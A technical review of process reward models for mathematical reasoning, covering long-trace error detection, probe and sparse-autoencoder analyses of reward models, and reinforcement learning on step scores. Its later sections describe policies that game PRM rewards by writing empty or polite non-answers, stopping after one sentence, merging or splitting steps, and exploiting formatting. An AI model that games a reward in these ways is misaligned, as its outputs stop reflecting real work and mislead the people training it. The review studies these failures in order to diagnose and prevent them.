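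The position of the lowest score is weak evidence by itself. A perfect "no error so far" score never rises, so its last value is always its lowest or tied for lowest. The missed errors in the 521 solutions are stronger evidence because they show that some PRMs give high scores to wrong steps.

Jia and colleagues saw a process reward model (PRM) turn into an outcome model during training. They had only final-answer labels, so they trained the model by using the highest predicted chance of error at any step as the prediction for the whole trace. The model soon made useful predictions only at the last step and gave a trivial value everywhere else. By the last step it has read the whole trace, so it could fit the labels without learning where errors occur. To fix this, they used a weighted average in which every step contributes, but steps with a higher predicted chance of error count more.

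### What happens as traces grow

Lee and colleagues compared outcome and process reward models by training a conventional and a generative version of each from the same base models. In mathematics, where people supplied the training labels, the conventional process model mostly beat the conventional outcome model. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects including law and health, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied the step labels. There the two conventional models did about equally well, the generative process model did worst, and the generative outcome model did best.

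The paper gives trace length as one reason. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, and rejects a trace if it rejects any step. A fully correct trace then passes 82% of the time with 10 steps, 36% with 50 and 13% with 100. The paper proves a more general result, that the squared error of a PRM's log score is at least proportional to the number of steps. The bound for outcome models is constant, but only because the theorem assumes that their random error doesn't grow with length, which has to be tested by experiment.

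The experiments support the argument only in part. As the number of steps grew, both PRMs became worse than the outcome models at judging whether answers were right. In best-of-N, the generative PRM also gained less over a majority vote in subjects with longer traces (a correlation of −0.61), but the conventional PRM showed almost no such relation (−0.06). The generative PRM's training data included a critique only if every step verdict matched the labels, which removed many long traces and left it with less training on the kind it did worst on. The traces in the experiments came from ordinary language models, so they provide little evidence about the much longer ones that reasoning models write.

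He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, directly tested error detection in long reasoning traces. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and a Gemini reasoning model, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens. Because the traces have so many steps, the team grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace, and people with advanced degrees marked every section that contained an error.

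The best model on DeltaBench, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 29.2, far below its 73.5 on ProcessBench, but length is only one difference between the two benchmarks. DeltaBench asks for all errors, not just the first, and more than half of its traces are on subjects outside mathematics. It also counted a section as wrong if the PRM's score was more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average, which roughly fixes how many sections the PRM flags. Reasoning models had no advantage as critics, and o1-preview scored below GPT-4o-mini. That result is from early 2025, before the much stronger verifiers that did well on Hard2Verify.

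More recent tests use agents, whose traces mix reasoning with actions such as searches and commands. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models judged the longest quarter of traces less accurately, and their accuracy at locating the first error fell more than their accuracy on single steps. This is expected, because finding the first error also requires the right verdict on every earlier step. Frontier models generally lost less accuracy than smaller open ones. A Gemini model got much worse on long traces without its reasoning mode but stayed fairly stable with it.

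*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) finds a similar limit in whole-trace judgements. Accuracy was fairly stable for traces under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several of the reward models and judges did worse than chance. An outcome model doesn't accumulate errors over many steps, but it still has to process the whole trace.

### PRMs built for long traces

Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model label 1.7 million samples under their rules, then trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. On steps from long traces, it had an F1 score of 82.8, compared with 76.8 for the Qwen PRM. But the test labels follow the new rules, so older PRMs lose points for having learned a different definition of a correct step. Best-of-64 selection avoids this problem, and on MATH500 the new PRM's choices were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On AIME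 2024, it tied with Math-Shepherd at eight of 30 problems (26.7%).

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) keeps step scores but adds a score for the whole trace, which can account for a recovery even when individual steps before it deserve low scores. The reward model is designed for the output of reasoning models, in which a long exploratory trace is followed by a tidier final response. It improved best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and training examples selected with it for other models were better than those chosen by human curators.

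### Does reflection deserve a high score?

All of these designs allow a trace to recover, but a reward model could also reward signs of reflection for their own sake. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces with such signs are more often correct. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on text and image problems, and used GPT-4o to record which of nine behaviours each trace contained. A behaviour's "lift" is the accuracy of traces that contain it minus the accuracy of those that don't.

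Reasoning models corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models. Reasoning models also considered alternatives and expressed uncertainty far more often. The table gives the lift in percentage points for these behaviours and for one that was no more common in reasoning models. The last two columns compare eight traces for the same question, using the two versions of Qwen3-4B on 250 MATH-500 problems.

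| Behaviour | All text models | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considering alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

The figure for matching confidence is hard to accept as it stands because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling, and 99.6% of the traces it credited with this behaviour were right. The label may mostly reflect whether the answer was correct. Nyandwi and colleagues reply that few lucky guesses received the label (3.4% in text models), but GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses.

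Traces with self-correction compare better with other traces when all of them answer the same question. Hard questions cause more mistakes and so more corrections, which makes corrected traces look worse when results from different questions are pooled. Among traces with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. On image-based mathematics, the gain associated with self-correction was smaller in larger models, falling from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. None of these figures establishes that adding a correction makes a trace more likely to be right.

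He et al. found that about 68% of the reflections in DeltaBench were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer, although they had deliberately chosen traces that were likely to contain errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) maps each trace as a branching graph and measures dead ends as the share of steps in failed branches. Across ten reasoning models, in mathematics and science, this share predicted correctness better than the trace's length or the amount of review. A dead end may contain no false statement, so a PRM that only detects errors would miss this signal.

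*Aligning Agents via Planning* found that some judges tended to favour agents that retried a failed action, even when the retry had no chance of working. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) proposes a stricter reward, under which a reflection must judge the previous step correctly before it can earn more for proposing a valid fix or a specific next step. In the pen example, "Wait, 36 − 5 is 31" would qualify, but the careful-sounding "Let me double-check: yes, 32 is right" would fail the first requirement because it confirms an error.

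## What do probes and sparse autoencoders find inside a reward model?

Editing a trace can show what changes its score, but not how the network computes it. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked inside the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM after finding that it helped some policies and not others. They conclude that the PRM responds to the formatting of reasoning models' traces rather than the mathematics.

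### Which policies the PRM helped

The team used the PRM to guide a search. At each step the policy wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line, and the search kept the one with the highest score. The table gives each policy's accuracy in percent without and with the search. The figure in brackets is the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in four independent attempts. The first three policies are reasoning models.

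| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 (56) | 74 → 72.8 (75) | 34 → 29.8 (39) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47 → 46.1 (55) | 72 → 70.0 (78) | 15 → 14.3 (21) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 (32) | 54 → 49.4 (65) | 15 → 14.0 (24) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 (42) | 66 → 68.8 (72) | 24 → 25.1 (33) |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 (31) | 40 → 54.6 (58) | 11 → 16.2 (22) |
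| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 (33) | 43 → 52.2 (60) | 10 → 14.7 (20) |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 (22) | 36 → 48.0 (53) | 11 → 19.5 (20) |

Dontsov and colleagues report relative gains of up to about 70% for standard mathematical models and relative losses of up to 14% for reasoning models. The changes are smaller in percentage points. For example, DeepSeekMath's 71% relative gain on OlympiadBench is a rise of 7.8 points.

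One result contradicts the paper's claim. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Llama, a reasoning model, rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, one of the largest gains in the table. The paper doesn't discuss this result, which may be a misprint, since it is the only case where the search scored above the figure in brackets. The other eight scores for reasoning models fell by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Some of these losses are small, such as Qwen3-8B's on MATH500, which amounts to about six problems.

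The reasoning models also had less to gain from the search. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH500 in one attempt and only 75% in four, while Mathstral went from 40% to 58%. This small gain could explain why the search didn't help Qwen3-8B, but not why its accuracy fell. Picking one of the five candidates at random would be the same as ordinary sampling, so if the losses are real, the PRM's choices were slightly worse than random.

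DeepSeekMath benefited from the search even though it was trained with reinforcement learning. The team therefore suspects that the long thinking in reasoning models' traces causes the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Predicting the score from early layers

To see how the PRM processes the two kinds of trace, the team trained linear probes to predict its score from the activations in each of its 28 layers. They used 12,000 steps from each policy, five sixths of them for training and the rest for testing. The measure of success was

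R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the probe) / (variance of the scores)

A probe that always predicts the average score gets about 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

For traces from standard models, R² was near 0 in the PRM's early layers and peaked in the second half of the network. For traces from reasoning models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer and kept rising. A network has done little processing by its second layer, so the team infers that the PRM judges reasoning models' traces by shallow pattern matching.

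The probes show that something simple predicts these scores, but the PRM may not be using it. If the PRM checks every step properly, and steps that begin with "Wait" tend to follow an error, a probe could predict part of the score from the word "Wait" even though later layers compute the score from the mathematics. The continued rise in R² also suggests that the later layers contribute to the score.

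The data split could be another reason for the high early scores. The paper doesn't say whether all steps from one problem went into the same part of the split. Each reasoning trace has many steps, so 12,000 steps cover fewer problems, and steps from the same trace often have similar scores. A probe could therefore do well by recognising problems from its training data. Testing it on new problems would rule this out.

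A probe can classify perfectly without detecting the property it was trained to find. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a Qwen3 language model to tell deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart, and the probes did so with 100% accuracy. Each kind of problem came from a different dataset, so the probes could have been recognising the dataset. When the researchers pushed the model's activations along the directions that separated the three kinds, the effect on accuracy was not clearly different from that of random directions (five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, p = 0.286).

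The other main control is weaker than it looks. Removing all linear information about the dataset from the activations reduced accuracy to chance, but the labels matched the datasets exactly, so this would have happened whatever the probes had detected.

### How Dontsov and colleagues chose 50 features

A probe can't show which patterns it has picked up, so the team also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the PRM's activations. An SAE's encoder turns the activations into feature values, almost all of them zero, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the activations from the nonzero values. Each SAE had 32,768 features, about 60 of which were active per token. The training text was 800 million tokens written by a Qwen mathematics model and DeepSeek-R1.

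The analysis covers layer 15, about halfway through the network. The SAE for this layer captured 73% of the variance in the activations, so anything in the other 27% was invisible to the analysis. To find features that fire more on reasoning models' traces, the team gave each feature f a preference score:

preference(f) = a_R(f) / (a_R(f) + a_S(f) + ε)

Here a_R is the feature's average activation per token on reasoning models' traces, a_S is its average on standard models' traces, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A feature that is equally active on both kinds of trace scores 0.5. To reach the cutoff of 0.7, a feature must be at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning models' traces as on standard models' traces.

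The team calculated this score for all 108 pairings of nine trace collections from reasoning models (three models on three datasets) with twelve from standard models. A feature had to score above 0.7 on at least 80% of the 72 pairs used for discovery and average above 0.7 across them. It then had to stay above 0.7 on the other 36 pairs and pass a significance test based on shuffled labels.

Of the 50 features that passed, 10 responded to mathematical content, such as equations, words like "remainder" and "slope", or typical phrases from worked solutions. The other 40 responded to whitespace, Unicode characters, punctuation and similar details. The paper calls this "direct mechanistic evidence" that the PRM relies on style.

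The 36 validation pairs reuse the same 21 collections as the discovery pairs, so an oddity in one policy's output could pass both discovery and validation. The paper also doesn't report what share of the features that prefer standard traces respond to formatting. If that share is 80% too, the PRM isn't treating reasoning models' traces differently in this respect.

The paper's account of the remaining features doesn't fit its formula either. It describes 99% of all features as barely able to tell the traces apart because they score below 0.1. By the formula, a feature that scores below 0.1 either fires at least nine times as strongly on standard traces or never fires at all and scores 0. If most of these features never fired, the 50 came from only about 330 candidates.

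### Present in the trace or behind the score

The formula for choosing features doesn't use the PRM's score. Suppose a feature fires on blank lines, is three times as active on reasoning models' traces, and has no effect on the PRM's score. It still qualifies, because its preference score is 0.75. A feature that halves the PRM's score when it fires on arithmetic mistakes would not qualify if it were equally active on both kinds of trace, because its preference score would be 0.5.

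The 80% figure therefore describes how the two kinds of trace differ, but does not establish what drives the reward. The team never switched any features off to test their effect on the reward. Some formatting features may be useful, for example by helping the PRM find where a step ends.

The same caution applies to probes. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on a policy's activations after the first step predicted whether the trace would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.787, but describes this signal in its subtitle as "diagnostic, not causal".

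The SAE itself may also favour features for formatting. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model to explain why in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Suppose the word "wait" always adds 1 unit of activity in one direction, while the reasoning itself adds about 0.1 in each of 100 directions, in a different combination every time. The two are equally strong overall, but if the pressure towards sparsity sets every value below 0.3 to zero, the feature for "wait" remains and almost everything about the reasoning disappears.

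Their experiments on language models are consistent with this. Much as Dontsov and colleagues did, they chose features that fired more on reasoning than on other text, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became active when they inserted a few associated tokens into text with no reasoning in it. For the remaining features, they used a language model to find other counterexamples, such as paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but no longer activated the feature. No feature met all of the paper's criteria for representing reasoning.

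An ablation of the 40 formatting features would test the claim about the PRM directly. It needs three runs on the same candidate steps: one with the PRM unchanged, one with its layer-15 activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and one with the reconstruction after setting the 40 features to zero. With s for the difference between the PRM's "correct" and "incorrect" logits, the effect of the features is

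effect = s(reconstruction with features off) − s(reconstruction)

The second run matters because an imperfect reconstruction can change the score by itself. The experimenter would repeat the test with the ten mathematical features and with random groups of 40 features that fire about as often and as strongly. If formatting causes the PRM's bad choices, switching off the 40 features should change which candidates the search keeps and restore the reasoning models' lost accuracy, while switching off a random group should do neither.

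A small effect would be harder to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that several features can carry the same information, and that a network can recover information removed at one token from other tokens. A simpler check, without SAEs, would be to change only the whitespace and special characters in the reasoning models' candidates to match standard traces, then rerun the search.

### Features that mark finished solutions

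The selection problem remains when a study compares good traces with bad ones instead of comparing two kinds of policy. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta et al., 2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward traces from reinforcement learning. It trained an SAE on the activations they produced in Llama-3.1-8B, which is a language model, not a reward model, and looked for features that separated the two groups.

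The selected features separated the traces well, with a silhouette score of 0.79. This measure is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was only 0.005. But the researchers had picked the features because they separated these same traces, so a high score was likely. When they put the traces through an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, even its best 50 features scored only 0.02.

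They then checked how well simple classifiers could separate the groups without using activations. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random good trace above a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the classifier could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.84 |
| Text without digits or answer markers | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning block, boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

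A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good traces and 69% of the bad ones. All of the good traces closed the reasoning block, compared with 83% of the bad ones. A classifier that checked only for the box would have an AUC of (1 + 0.99 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.65.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly marked finished solutions, not good reasoning. The controls don't quite prove this. The AUC of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20 either way. Removing digits and answer markers also barely hurt the text classifier, so something else in the wording must differ between the groups, perhaps because the low-reward traces answer harder questions. Still, a feature that separates the groups no better than a word count or a text classifier is poor evidence that the network represents the quality of reasoning. A fairer comparison would use finished solutions to the same question, some right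 and some wrong.

### SARM, a reward model built on features

In most reward models it is hard to trace how a feature affects the score, because many layers of computation come after it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, designed a reward model called SARM to avoid this. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers, and calculated the reward directly from the features:

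reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the last token of the response, and wᵢ is the feature's weight, learned from preferences between pairs of responses. Setting zᵢ to zero changes the reward by exactly −wᵢzᵢ.

The larger SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3. On the mathematics part, it scored 63.9, while a version with a random layer in place of the pretrained SAE scored 64.5, so the interpretable features brought no advantage in mathematics.

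The formula gives each feature's effect on the reward but not its meaning, so the team had GPT-4o describe the texts that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight received the label "Numerical calculations and problem-solving". Its three examples all end by stating a result, two of them after "Therefore, the answer is". SARM uses only the last token, so its features naturally activate on endings, but a feature that just marked finished solutions would also activate on these examples.

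Two of the three examples seem to answer the same question about heating water, but one gives 2,496 joules and the other 2,508. If the question is the same, at least one answer is wrong, yet the feature raises the reward for both.

The team's only causal test changed the weight of a safety-related feature. Rewards rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other responses. SARM's formula guarantees that a new weight affects only responses in which the feature is active, so the experiment shows that this feature fires selectively. *SAFER* (2025) reports a similar result for a more conventional reward model. Making a safety feature five times as strong raised the scores of preferred responses by 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 on 20 chat pairs.

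Zhang and colleagues don't report any such test on the mathematical features. One could set the weight of the calculation feature to zero and rescore correct and incorrect solutions that are equally complete. The correct solutions should lose more reward if the feature responds to good reasoning, and both should lose about the same if it responds to finished answers.

### Causal tests inside other reward models

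Many conventional reward models also calculate the score as a weighted sum, in their case of the final layer's activations, to which every earlier layer has contributed. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the components with the largest contributions are the most important ones in two outcome reward models for chat. For each of 64 components, Nadaf compared its direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching, which replaces the component's activations on a preferred response with those from a rejected one and reruns the rest of the network.

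A component's contribution to the score did not match the effect of patching it. The rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.256 for a Skywork model and −0.027 for another model, ArmoRM. On one pair of responses, the last layer's feed-forward component contributed most to Skywork's score (5.60 points), but patching the first layer's feed-forward component had the largest effect (30.31 points). Each correlation comes from a single pair, and a large effect is expected from patching the first layer because that also changes the input to everything after it. Even so, the size of a component's contribution is a poor guide to the effect of changing it. The software can't yet attribute a PRM's step scores in this way, and Nadaf had not run its SAE analysis on either model.

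In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation close to the one missing for the Qwen PRM, but on chat reward models. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown formatting and then remove the formatting without changing the words. Only the formatting differed within each pair, so any feature that changed had to be responding to it. They then set the ten features with the largest and most consistent changes to zero in six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B.

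The RM-Bench results are what we would expect if these features made the model reward formatting. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has more elaborate formatting, and fell by 5.1 points on the easy ones. Where both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by only 1.0 point.

Passing activations through the SAE also changed the scores by itself, and the main results don't separate this from the effect of switching off the ten features. Another experiment suggests that the choice of features mattered. When the team used only 50 pairs to choose ten features for one Skywork model, just three matched the original set. Switching off the new set raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 0.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the original set.

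Most of the formatting features that Sun and colleagues found in the Qwen PRM were in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only the first ten layers because the SAEs worked badly in later ones. An ablation at layer 15 alone could therefore miss much of the effect of formatting. Automatic labels can be wrong. One feature fired on the symbols that Markdown uses for bold and italic text, but GPT-4o-mini labeled it "references to data structures and functions used in programming".

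The closest causal test on mathematical reasoning is an older paper, *Causal Reward Adjustment*. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Math-Shepherd and on the same Qwen PRM that Dontsov and colleagues studied. They labelled wrong steps that had high scores, and selected features whose average activation on these steps differed clearly from that on all other steps. They then replaced each selected feature's value with a range of values from the rest of the data and averaged the resulting scores.

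Changing the selected features lowered the scores of the wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly affected the others. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either group. The selected features therefore influence the score, which Dontsov and colleagues never showed for theirs. But Song and colleagues don't identify what the features respond to. They assume it is style, although features that respond to particular kinds of mathematical mistake would also separate wrong steps from right ones.

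The labels may be unreliable too. The paper's appendix includes two more examples of supposedly wrong steps with high scores, but both solutions are correct. In one, the roots of 8x³ + 4ax² + 2bx + a have to multiply to 32. Their product is −a/8, so a is −256, which is the answer the trace gives. The appendix describes a sign error that does not appear in the trace. If many of the labels are wrong in this way, some of the selected features could mark good solutions that deserved their high scores. Pairs with the same mathematics in different formatting, like those of Sun and colleagues, would not need such labels, but neither team tried them on a PRM.

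## What does a policy learn when it is trained on these scores?

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to write text that the reward model scores highly, but most of the evidence so far comes from text written without that training. Many teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several traces for the same question and compares their rewards. A trace whose reward is above the group's average gets a positive advantage, which raises the probability of its tokens, and a trace whose reward is below the average gets a negative one.

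When this training goes wrong, the cause may be the reward model's scores or the formula that turns them into advantages. If a failure disappears when researchers change only the formula, the formula caused it. If the failure changes when they swap only the reward model, the scores contributed to it.

### Training on a PRM's score alone

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and the other used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The team also tracked accuracy.

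With the Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy now answered with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mistake, so a perfect error detector would also give it full marks. The Qwen PRM worked as intended, but freedom from error is a poor objective to maximise on its own. The Skywork PRM's scores were inaccurate, because they are meant to estimate the chance of reaching the right answer and were high for solutions that almost never reached it.

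However, the set-up made failure likely. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3% to 4% is about one problem. If a policy solves almost nothing, it produces almost no correct traces to reward, and even a good PRM would mostly be ranking wrong ones. We can't infer from this experiment how the same PRMs would affect a stronger policy on easier problems.

### How much of the gain was wording

To find out what the Skywork run had taught the policy, Tiwari and colleagues took its traces for AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording. The share of the gain that depended on wording is therefore

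(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

The paper attributes the other 57% to content, but that does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Rewording a trace mostly preserves its layout, the kinds of steps it contains and their order. A policy can learn to imitate all of these without solving more problems.

The 43% seems inconsistent with the PRM-BiasBench results, where rewording lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. One reason is that the benchmark results come from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, and the smaller Skywork model was far easier to fool when the team searched for text that inflates scores.

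The two findings could also both hold for a single PRM. Rewording an ordinary trace leaves its score about the same on average, because nobody chose the original wording to score well. Training does select wording that scores well, so almost any change to it lowers the score.

The team reports no scores for a needed control, reworded traces from the untrained policy. If rewording had also lowered those traces' scores by 0.05, the share of the gain due to learned wording would drop from 43% to 30%.

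### Adding up step scores

Both of those runs gave each trace a single score. When a PRM rewards every step, the training formula also has to settle how much credit a step gets for what follows it. The usual answer is a sum, in which the return of a step is its own reward plus all later ones, sometimes with a discount for distance. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum in a method called PURE. If w is the step with the lowest reward in a trace of n steps, then

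return(t) = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Suppose a policy writes two planning steps and then gets the solution wrong. The PRM in this work gives wrong steps negative rewards.

| Step | Reward | Return with the sum | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describes a plan | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2. Refines the plan | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3. Makes a wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
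| 4. States a wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Training on the sum of the step rewards makes the policy more likely to plan and less likely to calculate, even though the PRM scored every step sensibly. After enough updates, the policy writes plans but never solves the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the policy is given a trigonometric expression to evaluate and lists seven steps, including one to "add the results", without computing any numbers. If training uses the minimum reward instead of the sum, a wrong calculation also lowers the probability of the steps that led to it. The sum also grows with the number of steps that earn a positive reward, while the minimum stays within the range of a single reward.

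In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that needs no other change to the training code. It rescales each reward before the usual summation:

new r_i = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ exp(−r_j / T), summed over all steps j

With T = 0.1, the setting that worked best, the returns in the example become −0.49, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.01.

The team trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics policy on about 8,000 problems. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged around 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. When the reward was the minimum step score, the policy reached 49.3%, and reward hacking did not appear until step 270. Both runs used the same PRM, so the early collapse came from summing the scores.

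### Formulas that favour too few or too many steps

Another hack in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was to write the whole solution as one step. The training code splits a trace into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped using them. In the example, a long attempt to find the median of a triangle is written as a single step and ends with √545, but the right answer is 30.

The cause was a baseline, a typical reward that training subtracts so that only better-than-usual traces gain. An early version subtracted the average reward per step, b, once for every step. A trace of n steps with total reward R then starts with an advantage of

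R − n × b

With R = 0.6 and b = 0.1, a two-step trace gets 0.4 and a ten-step trace gets −0.4, although the PRM rated them equally. A baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps removed the problem.

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports the same arithmetic problem with a formula from earlier work, which gives each correct step in a K-step trace a reward of 1/K and then subtracts the average over all steps in the group. Before the subtraction, the rewards in a flawless trace add up to 1, whatever its length. But if the average is 0.1, subtracting it from every step reduces the total for a ten-step trace to 0 and the total for a one-step trace only to 0.9. The policy trained with this formula learned to put entire solutions into one step.

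A different formula pushed the policy the other way. Its reward was 0.6 for a favourable overall verdict plus 0.4 times the share of steps the reward model marked correct. The policy began to split simple operations into many small ones. It solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, reaching the same correct answer both times.

Doing this raises the reward by only about 0.011 when one step in 39 is flagged instead of one in 19, but even a gain this small can affect training. GRPO as used here divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. When all the traces for a question get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and the division scales these tiny differences up to the usual size of an advantage.

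Where a trace is cut into segments can determine whether training works. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the Qwen PRM's scores combined with a reward for the right final answer. Accuracy on MATH reached 64.4% when they cut traces where the policy was least certain of its next word, compared with 29.8% for evenly spaced cuts and 2.4% for random cuts.

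When trained without a reward for the final answer, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote shorter and shorter replies until it produced only meaningless strings. Ding and colleagues attribute this to how they convert scores into advantages. They subtract 0.5 from each score and divide the result by 0.289, so any step that scores below 0.5 becomes less likely. If a trace begins with several such steps, one good step later can't make up for them. They conclude that even perfectly estimated step rewards are unsafe to use on their own.

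Whether that is right depends on what the scores estimate. On a hard problem, a sound and necessary first step may leave only a 20% chance of success. If the score is a perfect estimate of that chance, the step gets an advantage of −1.04, and training makes it less likely. A perfect error detector would give the same step a score of 1 and an advantage of 1.73. Scoring steps this way avoids the problem Ding and colleagues describe, but it doesn't prevent the policy from writing one harmless sentence and stopping.

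### Why empty replies keep coming back

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking in PURE but didn't prevent it. Every run that relied only on the PRM eventually earned high rewards for replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or for empty replies.

The PRM doesn't penalise a missing solution because its training doesn't teach it to. Cheng and colleagues attribute this instead to its architecture, since it reads from left to right and scores a polite remark without access to whatever follows. But outcome reward models also read from left to right, and they learn to judge finished traces because their labels record whether the final answer was right. A PRM could learn to penalise a missing solution if its input marked the end of the trace and its labels counted an unfinished solution as a failure.

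Using the minimum step score also adds some pressure toward shorter traces, because deleting a step can never lower the minimum. If each step independently scores 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.3 otherwise, the expected minimum is 0.84 for a one-step trace and 0.51 for a ten-step trace.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* tests the effect of the reward model by keeping PURE's formula and changing the PRM. It compares two PRMs built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and the same PRM800K traces. One learned from the human labels, while the other learned without labels from a language model's own probabilities that steps were correct. Each PRM then provided the rewards for training three policies, with three runs per policy.

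The human-labelled PRM failed in fewer than 50 updates with the 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy and after several hundred with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policies ended up writing little more than a blank line, which this PRM scored at about 0.65. When the same two policies were trained with the PRM that had been trained without labels, they completed all 532 updates with no sign of hacking and scored higher on average than policies trained on verifiable rewards.

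Both PRMs failed when used to train a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy. By about update 30, the PRM trained on human labels was rewarding near-empty replies. With the other PRM, the policy wrote one correct opening step and stopped, starting at about update 100. For example, when asked to find a coefficient of a parabola, it replied only that it would start from the two given points on the curve, and the PRM gave this reply a score of 0.98.

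The researchers then trained a third PRM with ordinary supervised learning, like the first, but on labels produced by the second PRM, which had been trained without labels. The policy no longer gave near-empty replies and instead wrote a long solution as a single step. The researchers conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels, not the training procedure.

The result supports this for near-empty replies, since only the labels had changed. But the second and third PRMs learned from the same judgements in different ways, and the policy produced a bare opening with one and a full solution with the other. The paper classes both as one-step hacking. They are hardly the same failure, since the full solution shown in the paper is correct and only avoids step-by-step scoring.

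### Mixing in known answers

A reward for the right final answer should remove the incentive to give empty replies. Cheng and colleagues supplied known answers for a tenth of their problems and added a verifiable reward on those problems. The table shows average percent accuracy on five benchmarks. The runs with only verifiable rewards had known answers for every problem.

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Verifiable only | PRM and some verifiable |
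|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

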